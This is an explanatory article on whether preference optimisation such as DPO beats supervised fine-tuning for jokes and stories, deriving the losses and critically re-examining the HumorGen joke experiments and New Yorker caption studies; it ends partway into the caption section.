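# Does preference optimisation such as DPO improve on supervised fine-tuning for jokes, stories and other creative text?

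## Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and what counts as an improvement

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In SFT, developers give the model example answers and raise the probability that it produces them. In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the most common version, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers often use both methods, starting with SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

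It is less clear whether preference optimisation helps with jokes, stories and verse. Some experiments showed no gain over SFT, some showed a small gain, and some showed a large gain when the SFT step had been weak. Interpreting these results requires a basic understanding of the two training losses and some care about what "better" means for a text that has no correct version.

### Learning from examples

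A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of that answer, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

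averaged over the examples. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token makes its own contribution. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Training shifts the weights so that the example's tokens become more probable.

This loss has no term for bad answers, so training can make them more probable too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a set of dialogue comparisons. The answers that raters had rejected also became more probable, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. The model was learning what dialogue looks like, and both kinds of answer look like dialogue. The same would probably happen with jokes, because a model trained on good ones learns the form of a joke, which bad jokes share.

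### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To get from such pairs to a training signal, one needs some account of how verdicts arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and sets the chance that a rater prefers the first answer to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

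When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by one, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two, an 88% chance. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

Before DPO, developers used the pairs in two stages, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a reward model to predict the verdicts. Then they trained the language model to write answers with a high reward, while charging it for moving away from where it started:

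$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the model being trained. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. The second stage typically used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has to sample new answers throughout training and is hard to tune.

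DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling. Suppose for a moment that someone knows the reward. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little rearranging, the objective above becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

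That is no use as a recipe, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text anyone could write. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers share a prompt, hence the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and since only the gap counts, that term cancels. What remains is to write the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$ and to look for the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable:

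$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the chosen answer's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the frozen reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. Computing the loss requires four probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each model.

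This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap grows by 5, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.474. The last row below shows different changes in the two log-probabilities that give the same loss.

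| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Growth of the gap | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.474 |

The loss is the same in the second and third rows, even though the good answer has become about seven times as probable in the second and about one-seventh as probable in the third.

The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the *negative* gap term, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the worked example. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore count for less, though never quite zero. A smaller $\beta$ also requires the model to move further from the reference for the same reduction in loss. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same growth of 5 brings the loss down only to 0.668, and the model must move ten times as far to reach 0.474. Two experiments that both report "DPO"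 can therefore differ considerably because of $\beta$ alone.

### When the good answer becomes less probable

The outcome in the third row of the table is very common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever probability the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other texts. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if the texts that gain are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

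Their simplest experiments, with one-word answers, produced both. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the answers that became more likely were mostly other spellings of yes. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. The effect also appeared at a more practical scale, when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

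Their analysis traces the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Raising the probability of one answer while lowering that of the other then largely cancels out, and the remaining update can favour different answers altogether. This could plausibly affect humour, because a good and a bad joke may have nearly the same wording. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a study of captions for New Yorker cartoons, notes that a minor change of wording can drastically change how funny a caption is. Pairs from two different writers would be less affected.

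*DPO-Shift* (2025) also found falls outside the training data. On test pairs, both the chosen and the rejected answers became much less probable after DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, which is nearly always so, the optimum of that weaker objective leaves every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability.

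They also ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs (passes through the data), using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and $\beta = 0.01$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the model's original output. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later one. These answers were therefore already losing probability when the DPO model was at least matching the original, which suggests that a falling probability is not a failure in itself. Training for too many epochs clearly did make the output worse, so if DPO shows no gain on a creative task, the cause may be the training schedule and not the method.

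One common remedy is to add a small SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights between 0.01 and 0.5 for that term, and 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general requests. Razin and colleagues protected their refusal model better by removing the pairs with the most similar answers.

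### ORPO and best-of-N sampling

ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference optimisation in one step. It starts from a model without prior SFT, needs no reference model, and minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ comes from the log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens, so that length does not dominate. If $P$ is 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the rejected one, the odds are 0.25 and 0.111, their ratio is 2.25, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\log 2.25) \approx 0.37$. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the second term adds only 0.04 to an SFT loss of 1.61, so ORPO mostly imitates the chosen answer and only lightly penalises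 the rejected one. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval when trained with ORPO, against 48.4% with SFT alone and 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. If there are no ties, the scorer ranks that answer above a fresh single answer N/(N+1) of the time, or 91% for N = 10. Whether readers agree depends on the scorer. The model has to write N answers for every one the user sees, for as long as the system is in use. Selection also moves the output away from the original model's, though not by much. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for N = 10, as an upper bound on the KL divergence and shows that the true value can be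 lower. Best-of-N is a useful baseline for DPO because it shows how much a scorer can achieve just by selecting among texts the model could already write.

### Tasks with no correct answer

Creative writing differs in three ways from the tasks on which researchers usually test these methods. First, a prompt can have many good answers. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a story about a dog on the moon, which could produce an adventure or a study of loneliness. An SFT example therefore shows the model only one of many good answers.

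Raters also disagree. Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of The New Yorker who co-wrote *Humor in AI*, calls humour "notoriously subjective", and the study's results support this. Crowd workers compared a caption from a contest's top ten with one ranked around 1,000th, and picked the higher-ranked caption about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When comparing groups of ten captions, workers did no better, but an expert, whom the study describes as the magazine's former cartoon editor, was right 94% of the time.

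This kind of disagreement weakens the training signal. If 60% of readers prefer one joke to another, the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward gap at only $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A dataset with a single verdict on that pair doesn't record how readers split, and the DPO loss on the pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Disagreement also makes improvement harder to measure. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so an evaluation can easily miss a small real gain or show one that doesn't exist.

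The last difference is that a program can run tests on code or compare a sum with the known result, but it can't check whether a story is good. Stories have to be judged by readers, or by models that estimate readers' judgements.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on jokes, runs DPO on pairs of jokes, and finds that the second model is funnier. The contrast between chosen and rejected jokes may be the reason. But the second model has also had more training, on more jokes, some of which may be better than any in the first set. Sorting this out takes three models:

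- SFT alone;
- SFT continued on the chosen answers from the preference pairs;
- SFT followed by DPO on the same pairs.

The second model and the DPO model are trained on the same good answers, but only the DPO model is also trained on the rejected ones. If the DPO model beats the first model but not the second, the gain came from the new good answers.

The 2023 paper on DPO included such a baseline, called Preferred-FT. In its summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT model further on the preferred summaries, which brought no significant improvement. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in about 57%. The dialogue experiment was a weaker test because no SFT model was available. The team made one by training on the chosen replies, so Preferred-FT was also the reference model for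 DPO, and there was no separate SFT model to compare them with.

More recent work on general abilities shows the same pattern more starkly. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs written by weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. *Olmo 3* similarly reports that more SFT on the chosen answers lowered every score, while DPO produced strong gains in mathematics and code when the same answers were paired with answers from a much smaller model.

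Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from answers worse than its own because the difference between two answers gives a direction, which the model can follow beyond both of them. One of their demonstrations uses bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. In creative text, DPO may likewise amplify length or similes if the better stories in a dataset also happen to be longer or contain more similes.

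These results do not settle the matter for writing, because continued SFT had a handicap in both studies: its examples were no better than what the model could already do, or had already seen. A collection of prize-winning captions or popular stories may be well above the model's own level, and then plain imitation has something to teach. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give theoretical grounds for expecting the two methods to converge in such cases. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

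$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

When the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, this is $\pi_w$, the same distribution that SFT on the chosen answers aims at. Pan and colleagues also found in experiments that improving the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues put more weight on the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, but they also found that the chosen answers must not be much worse than the model's own. For any creative experiment, the first fact to establish is therefore how good the chosen texts are compared with what the SFT model already writes.

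### Three kinds of gain

"Better" can mean several things. The most familiar is judged quality, which Chung and colleagues define as the average reward over N answers to the same prompt. They measure diversity separately, as the average distance between pairs of those answers, and build it into training with a weighted form of DPO. A third measure is the quality of the best answer among several, which matters most to a writer who asks for ten jokes and will use one.

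A model can improve on one of the three without improving on the others. Suppose one model writes ten jokes that readers all rate 6 out of 10, and another writes eight that they rate 4 and two that they rate 9. The first has the higher average, 6 to 5, but a comedian would want the second because it wrote the two best jokes.

DPO could plausibly narrow the range of answers a model gives. In Pan and colleagues' formula, an answer's weight is multiplied by the ratio of its frequency among the chosen texts to its frequency among the rejected ones, raised to the tenth power when $\beta = 0.1$. An answer twice as common among the chosen texts therefore has its weight multiplied by 1,024, while one equally common in both keeps the weight it had. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still moves the model towards a narrower range unless the chosen texts are themselves varied. Selecting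 outputs with a scorer can also reduce variety. When Zhang and colleagues applied best-of-N to captions by Mistral-7B, its groups of ten won 35.7% of comparisons with middling human entries, up from 25.8%, but the captions became more alike. When the judge compared only the funniest caption from each group, the win rate fell from 12.6% to 10.4%.

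## Jokes from news headlines: the HumorGen experiments

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, compared SFT and DPO on jokes about the news. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a fairly small general-purpose model, on thousands of jokes written by larger models, then trained it further with either DPO or their own method, O-GRPO. According to an LLM judge, SFT made the model far funnier, DPO made little further difference, and O-GRPO made it slightly worse. They call this a "data quality ceiling" and argue that preference optimisation adds nothing once the SFT examples are good and varied enough.

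Their ratings show that this DPO run brought no large gain. They are weaker evidence for a ceiling, because the preference pairs were noisy, the DPO run has some odd features, and very few people compared the two models.

### Making and ranking the jokes

The prompts were 1,200 news headlines and word pairs from the SemEval-2026 humour task, a competition for joke-writing systems. For each prompt, two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote 24 jokes between them, four in each of six comic personas. The personas were meant to keep the models from falling back on a few stock jokes, as models tend to do when simply told to be funny. The Neurotic, for example, had to worry about a tiny detail of the headline in the style of George Costanza, the anxious friend in the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

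Llama 3.3-70B, another language model, then compared jokes for the same prompt two at a time and picked the funnier one. It had clear tastes:

| Persona | Type of humour | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotic | Anxiety and overthinking | 63.4% |
| Absurdist | Surreal logic | 55.8% |
| Cynic | Sarcasm about hypocrisy | 55.2% |
| Observer | Oddities of everyday life | 49.1% |
| Optimist | Silly silver linings | 41.1% |
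| Wordsmith | Puns and double meanings | 34.9% |

A model trained on this judge's choices will learn to fret more and pun less, whether or not readers want that.

Ajayi and Mitra built three training sets from the rankings. The SFT set contained the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt, 12,000 in all. They used ten instead of one to expose the model to several styles of humour. The DPO set contained five pairs per prompt, 6,000 in all, each matching a random joke from the top five with a random joke from the bottom five. The O-GRPO set contained all 24 jokes for each prompt.

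According to the model card for the DPO version, Carnegie Mellon University's *HumorGen DPO 7B*, the preference pairs came from a tournament system called HumorRank. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) describes the system as a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess where entrants mostly meet others with similar records. The paper's settings allow at most three rounds.

The ratings in one published ranking, for a headline about Denzel Washington no longer watching movies, fit a three-round Swiss tournament. With 24 entrants and no ties, such a tournament leaves three jokes with three wins, nine with two, nine with one and three with none. In the published ranking, the top three jokes have ratings of about 1053, the fourth has 1019, the 21st has 981 and the last three have about 947. A joke's place in the training data therefore seems to have depended on the results of about three matches.

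Such a tournament produces the same steps whatever the jokes are like. Even if Llama's verdicts had been random, three jokes would have finished unbeaten and three without a win. The persona results show that the verdicts weren't random, but the ratings alone can't support the "sharp quality gap" the paper describes between chosen and rejected jokes. In the Washington example, a rambling monologue about popcorn buckets and becoming a mime came second, while a one-line quip that even Washington is tired of seeing himself on screen was among the three winless jokes. Many readers would probably prefer the quip.

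### SFT and DPO in the ratings

To test the models, Ajayi and Mitra had them write jokes for headlines kept out of training. A judge compared the jokes in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into ratings on the Elo scale. On that scale, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

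With Llama 3.3-70B as the judge, the SFT model scored a rating of 1128.14 and the DPO model 1123.72, which implies that SFT would win about 50.6% of direct comparisons. With a Qwen model as the judge, DPO led by 1138.05 to 1132.41, which implies that DPO would win about 50.8%. O-GRPO scored 1071.13 and would lose to SFT about 58% of the time. The untuned Qwen model scored 643.01 and would lose to SFT about 94% of the time.

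A larger leaderboard, with 17 models and 50 headlines, shows how uncertain these figures are. Its ratings are all somewhat higher because the scale depends on which models are compared, but the gaps between ratings are similar. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Chance that SFT beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1379.0 | 1348.3 to 1418.4 | 21% |
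| Kimi-K2 | 1285.6 | 1259.8 to 1327.1 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1254.0 | 1221.8 to 1279.5 | 35% |
| HumorGen SFT | 1145.2 | 1120.4 to 1177.0 | n/a |
| HumorGen DPO | 1137.3 | 1110.1 to 1165.1 | 51% |
| HumorGen O-GRPO | 1093.5 | 1061.2 to 1121.6 | 57% |
| SFT with reasoning | 1059.2 | 1030.4 to 1086.5 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1049.6 | 1023.1 to 1075.4 | 63% |
| DPO with reasoning | 1037.9 | 1017.0 to 1064.5 | 65% |
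| O-GRPO with reasoning | 957.4 | 933.6 to 984.2 | 75% |
| O-GRPO, rank-normalised | 955.2 | 930.4 to 988.2 | 75% |
| SFT, then a comedian's jokes | 733.1 | 706.3 to 760.4 | 91% |
| Untuned Qwen 2.5 7B | 685.8 | 647.9 to 715.6 | 93% |

The intervals for SFT and DPO overlap almost completely. If their errors are independent, the true gap could range from about 32 points in DPO's favour to 47 in SFT's, which corresponds to a DPO win rate between 55% and 43%. The tournament therefore rules out a large improvement from DPO but not a modest one, such as a 55% win rate, which would be a respectable result for a second training stage.

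In an earlier version of the paper, which compared 13 models on 50 headlines, SFT won 59.5% of its matches and DPO won 59.0%. If each pair of models was compared once per headline, each model had 600 matches, and the gap between SFT and DPO was three wins.

The advantage over the untuned model is too large to be an accident of sampling, and a second judge found nearly the same gap. In a separate tournament on 300 headlines, Ajayi and Mitra found that the SFT model led untuned Qwen by 555 points with Llama 3.3-70B judging and by 503 with Qwen 2.5-72B. The second judge was a useful check because Llama had also picked the training jokes and could be expected to favour a model that imitates them. Llama did rank its own jokes only eighth out of nine. In a small trial on five headlines, by contrast, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each preferred their own jokes in 87.5% of the relevant comparisons, and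 Ajayi and Mitra rejected both as judges. Llama and Qwen may still share preferences that human readers would not.

### O-GRPO

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each compares with the group's average. O-GRPO is an offline version that uses the 24 existing jokes. It first turns each joke's rating $r_i$ into an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations by which the rating lies above or below the mean for that prompt:

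$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

It then turns the advantages into weights and minimises a weighted SFT loss:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(A_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(A_j/T)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Ajayi and Mitra set the temperature $T$ to 1. Exponentials are always positive, so every weight is positive and the loss rewards the model for making any of the 24 jokes more probable, although the paper describes the objective as suppressing the weaker ones. In ordinary GRPO, an answer that scores below the group's average has a negative advantage, and training lowers its probability. O-GRPO is therefore closer to SFT with uneven weights than to DPO, and its poor result is weak evidence about the value of learning from rejected jokes.

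The paper leaves out the jokes in the middle of the ranking for the Washington headline. If those jokes have the ratings that a three-round tournament would give them, the weights in this example are roughly as follows.

| Matches won | Number of jokes | Weight of each joke | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.142 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.048 | 43% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.005 | 1% |

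About 14% of the training signal went into imitating jokes that lost more matches than they won. SFT used only the top ten, which excluded such jokes, and this may be why it did better.

Ajayi and Mitra investigated a different explanation, that the advantages were skewed. The advantages had a mean of zero by construction but a median of −0.479, and capping the top two ratings for each prompt barely changed this. They next tried RankNorm, which used each joke's rank instead of its rating. This made the advantages symmetrical but sharply lowered the model's rating, from 1093.50 to 955.15. They conclude that forcing symmetry penalises good jokes and rewards poor ones.

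The original skew was probably slight. The median advantage was −0.479, but only 50.5% of the advantages were negative, so almost no jokes had an advantage between −0.479 and zero. That would be expected if most jokes had won either one match or two. The ratings would then fall into clusters with a gap in the middle, and a tiny surplus of negative values would be enough to put the median in the cluster just below the gap.

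RankNorm also made the weights more even. The standard deviation reported for its advantages, 0.602, matches that of 24 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. At the same temperature, the top three jokes would receive 26% of the weight instead of 43%, and the bottom half would receive 26% instead of 14%. More of the training would therefore go to jokes that the judge ranked low. That is consistent with a fall, but 138 points seems large for such a shift, and something else may also have gone wrong.

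### Reasoning traces and a comedian's jokes

The teacher models had written brief, in-character reasoning before each joke. Ajayi and Mitra trained a second set of models to write this reasoning and then the joke, and removed the reasoning before the judge saw the result. Each model scored lower than its counterpart without reasoning, by 86 points for SFT, 99 for DPO and 136 for O-GRPO. Carnegie Mellon University's model card *HumorGen GRPO Think 7B* describes the O-GRPO version with reasoning as the strongest of the set, although it has the lowest rating of the six main HumorGen models.

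Ajayi and Mitra attribute the drop to an "explainer trap", in which a model that has learned to analyse jokes starts explaining them. Their examples only partly support this. For a headline about Brazil hosting the COP30 climate talks, the ordinary SFT model's joke compared the arrangement to asking an arsonist to sell insurance. The reasoning version's joke was about hoping that Brazil could also fix its toaster, which is weak but doesn't explain anything. Another possible cause is that the reasoning took up much of the training text, so less of the loss depended on the wording of the joke.

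Ajayi and Mitra also continued SFT on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli. The model's rating in the earlier tournament fell from 1083.9 to 653.1, close to the untuned model's 607.1. The new model repeatedly responded to headlines with riddles that begin "Why did" and end with a laboured pun. They attribute this to stand-up depending on timing and delivery, which are lost in text.

That may be part of it. But the jokes were written text from a page of topical humour on Eli's website, and riddles of this kind are more typical of a small language model than of a stand-up act. The fine-tuning may have undone some of what the model had learned without replacing it with Eli's style. The judge was also already biased against puns, and the human evaluation didn't include this model. The result supports the general claim that the choice of SFT examples matters a great deal, but it involves a single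 comedian and fewer than a thousand jokes, so it doesn't show that human jokes are worse training material than synthetic ones.

### The evidence for a ceiling

HumorGen has one strength as a test of DPO, which is that the DPO stage added no new good jokes, only bad ones for contrast. The chosen jokes came from the top five for each prompt, and the SFT set already contained the top ten. If the DPO model had won, better examples could not have explained the gain, though extra training on the same ones might have contributed.

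The theory also gives some reason to expect a null result here. In Pan and colleagues' analysis, the quality of the chosen answers matters most for DPO, and SFT had already used those answers. Both jokes in every pair also came from the teacher models, so the rejected examples included none of the student's own bad jokes. DPO may therefore have trained the student to avoid mistakes it wasn't likely to make.

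A ceiling would mean that DPO failed to help because the SFT data were already good, which is a stronger claim than a null result. Testing it would require checking whether DPO helps after SFT on worse jokes. The closest evidence in HumorGen comes from the two models with reasoning. The SFT version was rated 86 points below the ordinary SFT model, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet DPO lowered its rating by another 21 points. These models learned from the same jokes as the ordinary ones, so this isn't a proper test of data quality, but the drop is not what one would expect from a ceiling.

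The SFT model also had room to improve by the judge's standard. Kimi-K2, one of its teachers, would beat it about 69% of the time, and GPT-5 about 79%. DPO did not bring the model closer to them, although a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to close that gap by any method. The team seems to have accepted this result, since Carnegie Mellon University's *HumorGen* project page lists the later general joke models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as SFT models only.

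### Problems with the DPO run

The training settings are another possible explanation. Ajayi and Mitra used LoRA throughout, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, which is 400 times lower. Rates near $5 \times 10^{-7}$ are common when DPO trains all of a model's weights, but LoRA usually needs higher ones.

DPO had much less scope than SFT to change the model. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so over the 1,550 steps of the DPO run a weight could move by roughly 0.0008 at most. The limit for SFT, whose learning rate fell steadily during training, is around 0.14.

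The DPO learning rate may still have been high enough. The comedian run changed the model's style completely, even though by the same calculation it could move each weight by only about 0.003. A run with a higher rate would settle the question.

The loss on held-out pairs is more puzzling. DPO normally starts at a loss of 0.693, and the loss should fall during training if the model is learning preferences that carry over to new pairs. The lowest held-out loss in the DPO run was 0.742. Ajayi and Mitra stopped training early, after more than four epochs, because the held-out loss was no longer improving. It had presumably been falling for most of that time, from an even higher starting point.

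That shouldn't happen if the SFT model was both the starting point and the reference, but it could if the reference was the untuned Qwen model. The gap in the DPO loss would then include SFT's effect on the probabilities of the two jokes, and SFT changes some jokes' probabilities much more than others. Suppose the gap averaged zero but was typically about 6.3 in either direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would average 0.742 before any DPO training.

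The model card gives some support for this explanation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, DPO training started from the SFT model. Yet the card's sample code loads the DPO adapter, the file of added LoRA weights, directly onto untuned Qwen, so this one adapter seems to hold the changes from both stages. In such cases, common training software computes the reference probabilities with the adapter switched off, which would make untuned Qwen the reference. Neither the card nor the paper names the reference model, so this is an inference from the loss and the code.

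The model's loss on held-out pairs stayed above that of a model that gives both jokes in each pair the same reward, so there is no sign that DPO learned the judge's preferences well enough to apply them to new pairs. The cause could be the low learning rate, the reference model, or rankings based on three verdicts per joke. In any of these cases, the lack of improvement is better evidence about this run than about DPO for humour in general.

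### The human evaluation

Ajayi and Mitra also asked three master's students in computer science or AI to judge 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. The students were selected from 12 candidates, partly because they agreed with one another on a qualifying test. The pairs covered 12 comparisons with five pairs each, including SFT against untuned Qwen, SFT against its teacher, and SFT against DPO.

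The three judges were unanimous on 19 of the 60 pairs (31.7%). If all three had guessed, they would have been unanimous on 15 pairs (25%) on average, and on 19 or more about 15% of the time. Llama agreed with the majority on 35 pairs. A guessing judge would agree on 30 on average, and on 35 or more about 12% of the time. These 60 pairs can't establish that the agreement is "well above chance", which is how Ajayi and Mitra describe it.

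Llama's choices agreed with 52.4% of the individual votes. Combined with its 35 matches, this implies that they agreed with the raters on only about 9 of the 19 unanimous pairs. A good judge should do best on those pairs, since the difference between the jokes was apparently clearest there.

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412 for the three raters and the judge together. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported value looks surprisingly high beside the other agreement figures, which should give an alpha of only about 0.07 if each vote is recorded as a choice between the first joke and the second.

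How the votes were recorded may explain the difference. In the HumorRank study, Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model. The alpha calculation then underestimates chance agreement, because it allows for many possible names when a rater can choose between only two in each pair. If they did the same here, raters choosing at random would have had an alpha of about 0.37.

These doubts apply to all the comparisons, but the one between SFT and DPO also used very little data, with only five pairs and 15 votes. Even if the majority of raters had favoured the same model on all five pairs, that would happen by chance one time in 16.

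## Captions for New Yorker cartoons

HumorGen's DPO model was no funnier than its SFT model, but two years earlier Zhang and colleagues had found a large difference between the two methods on captions for New Yorker cartoons. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. SFT made its captions worse than the untuned model's, while DPO made them better. This is still the main evidence that DPO can beat SFT at humour, although the models are now several generations old.

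### The contest and its ratings

Every week The New Yorker publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. It receives about 6,000 entries on average. Editors remove the offensive and plainly unfunny ones, and the public rates the rest as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The rating system shows well-rated captions more often, so captions in the top 5% receive 821 ratings on average, compared with about 85 for those in the bottom half. The dataset covers 365 contests, with 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings.

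Most of the captions are not very funny. The average rating is 1.21, so at least 78% of the ratings for an average caption are "unfunny". Even captions in the top ten average only 1.82.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of human captions per training cartoon. They accepted a pair only if the average ratings $R_w$ and $R_l$ were far enough apart:

$$R_w - R_l \;\ge\; 3\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}.$$

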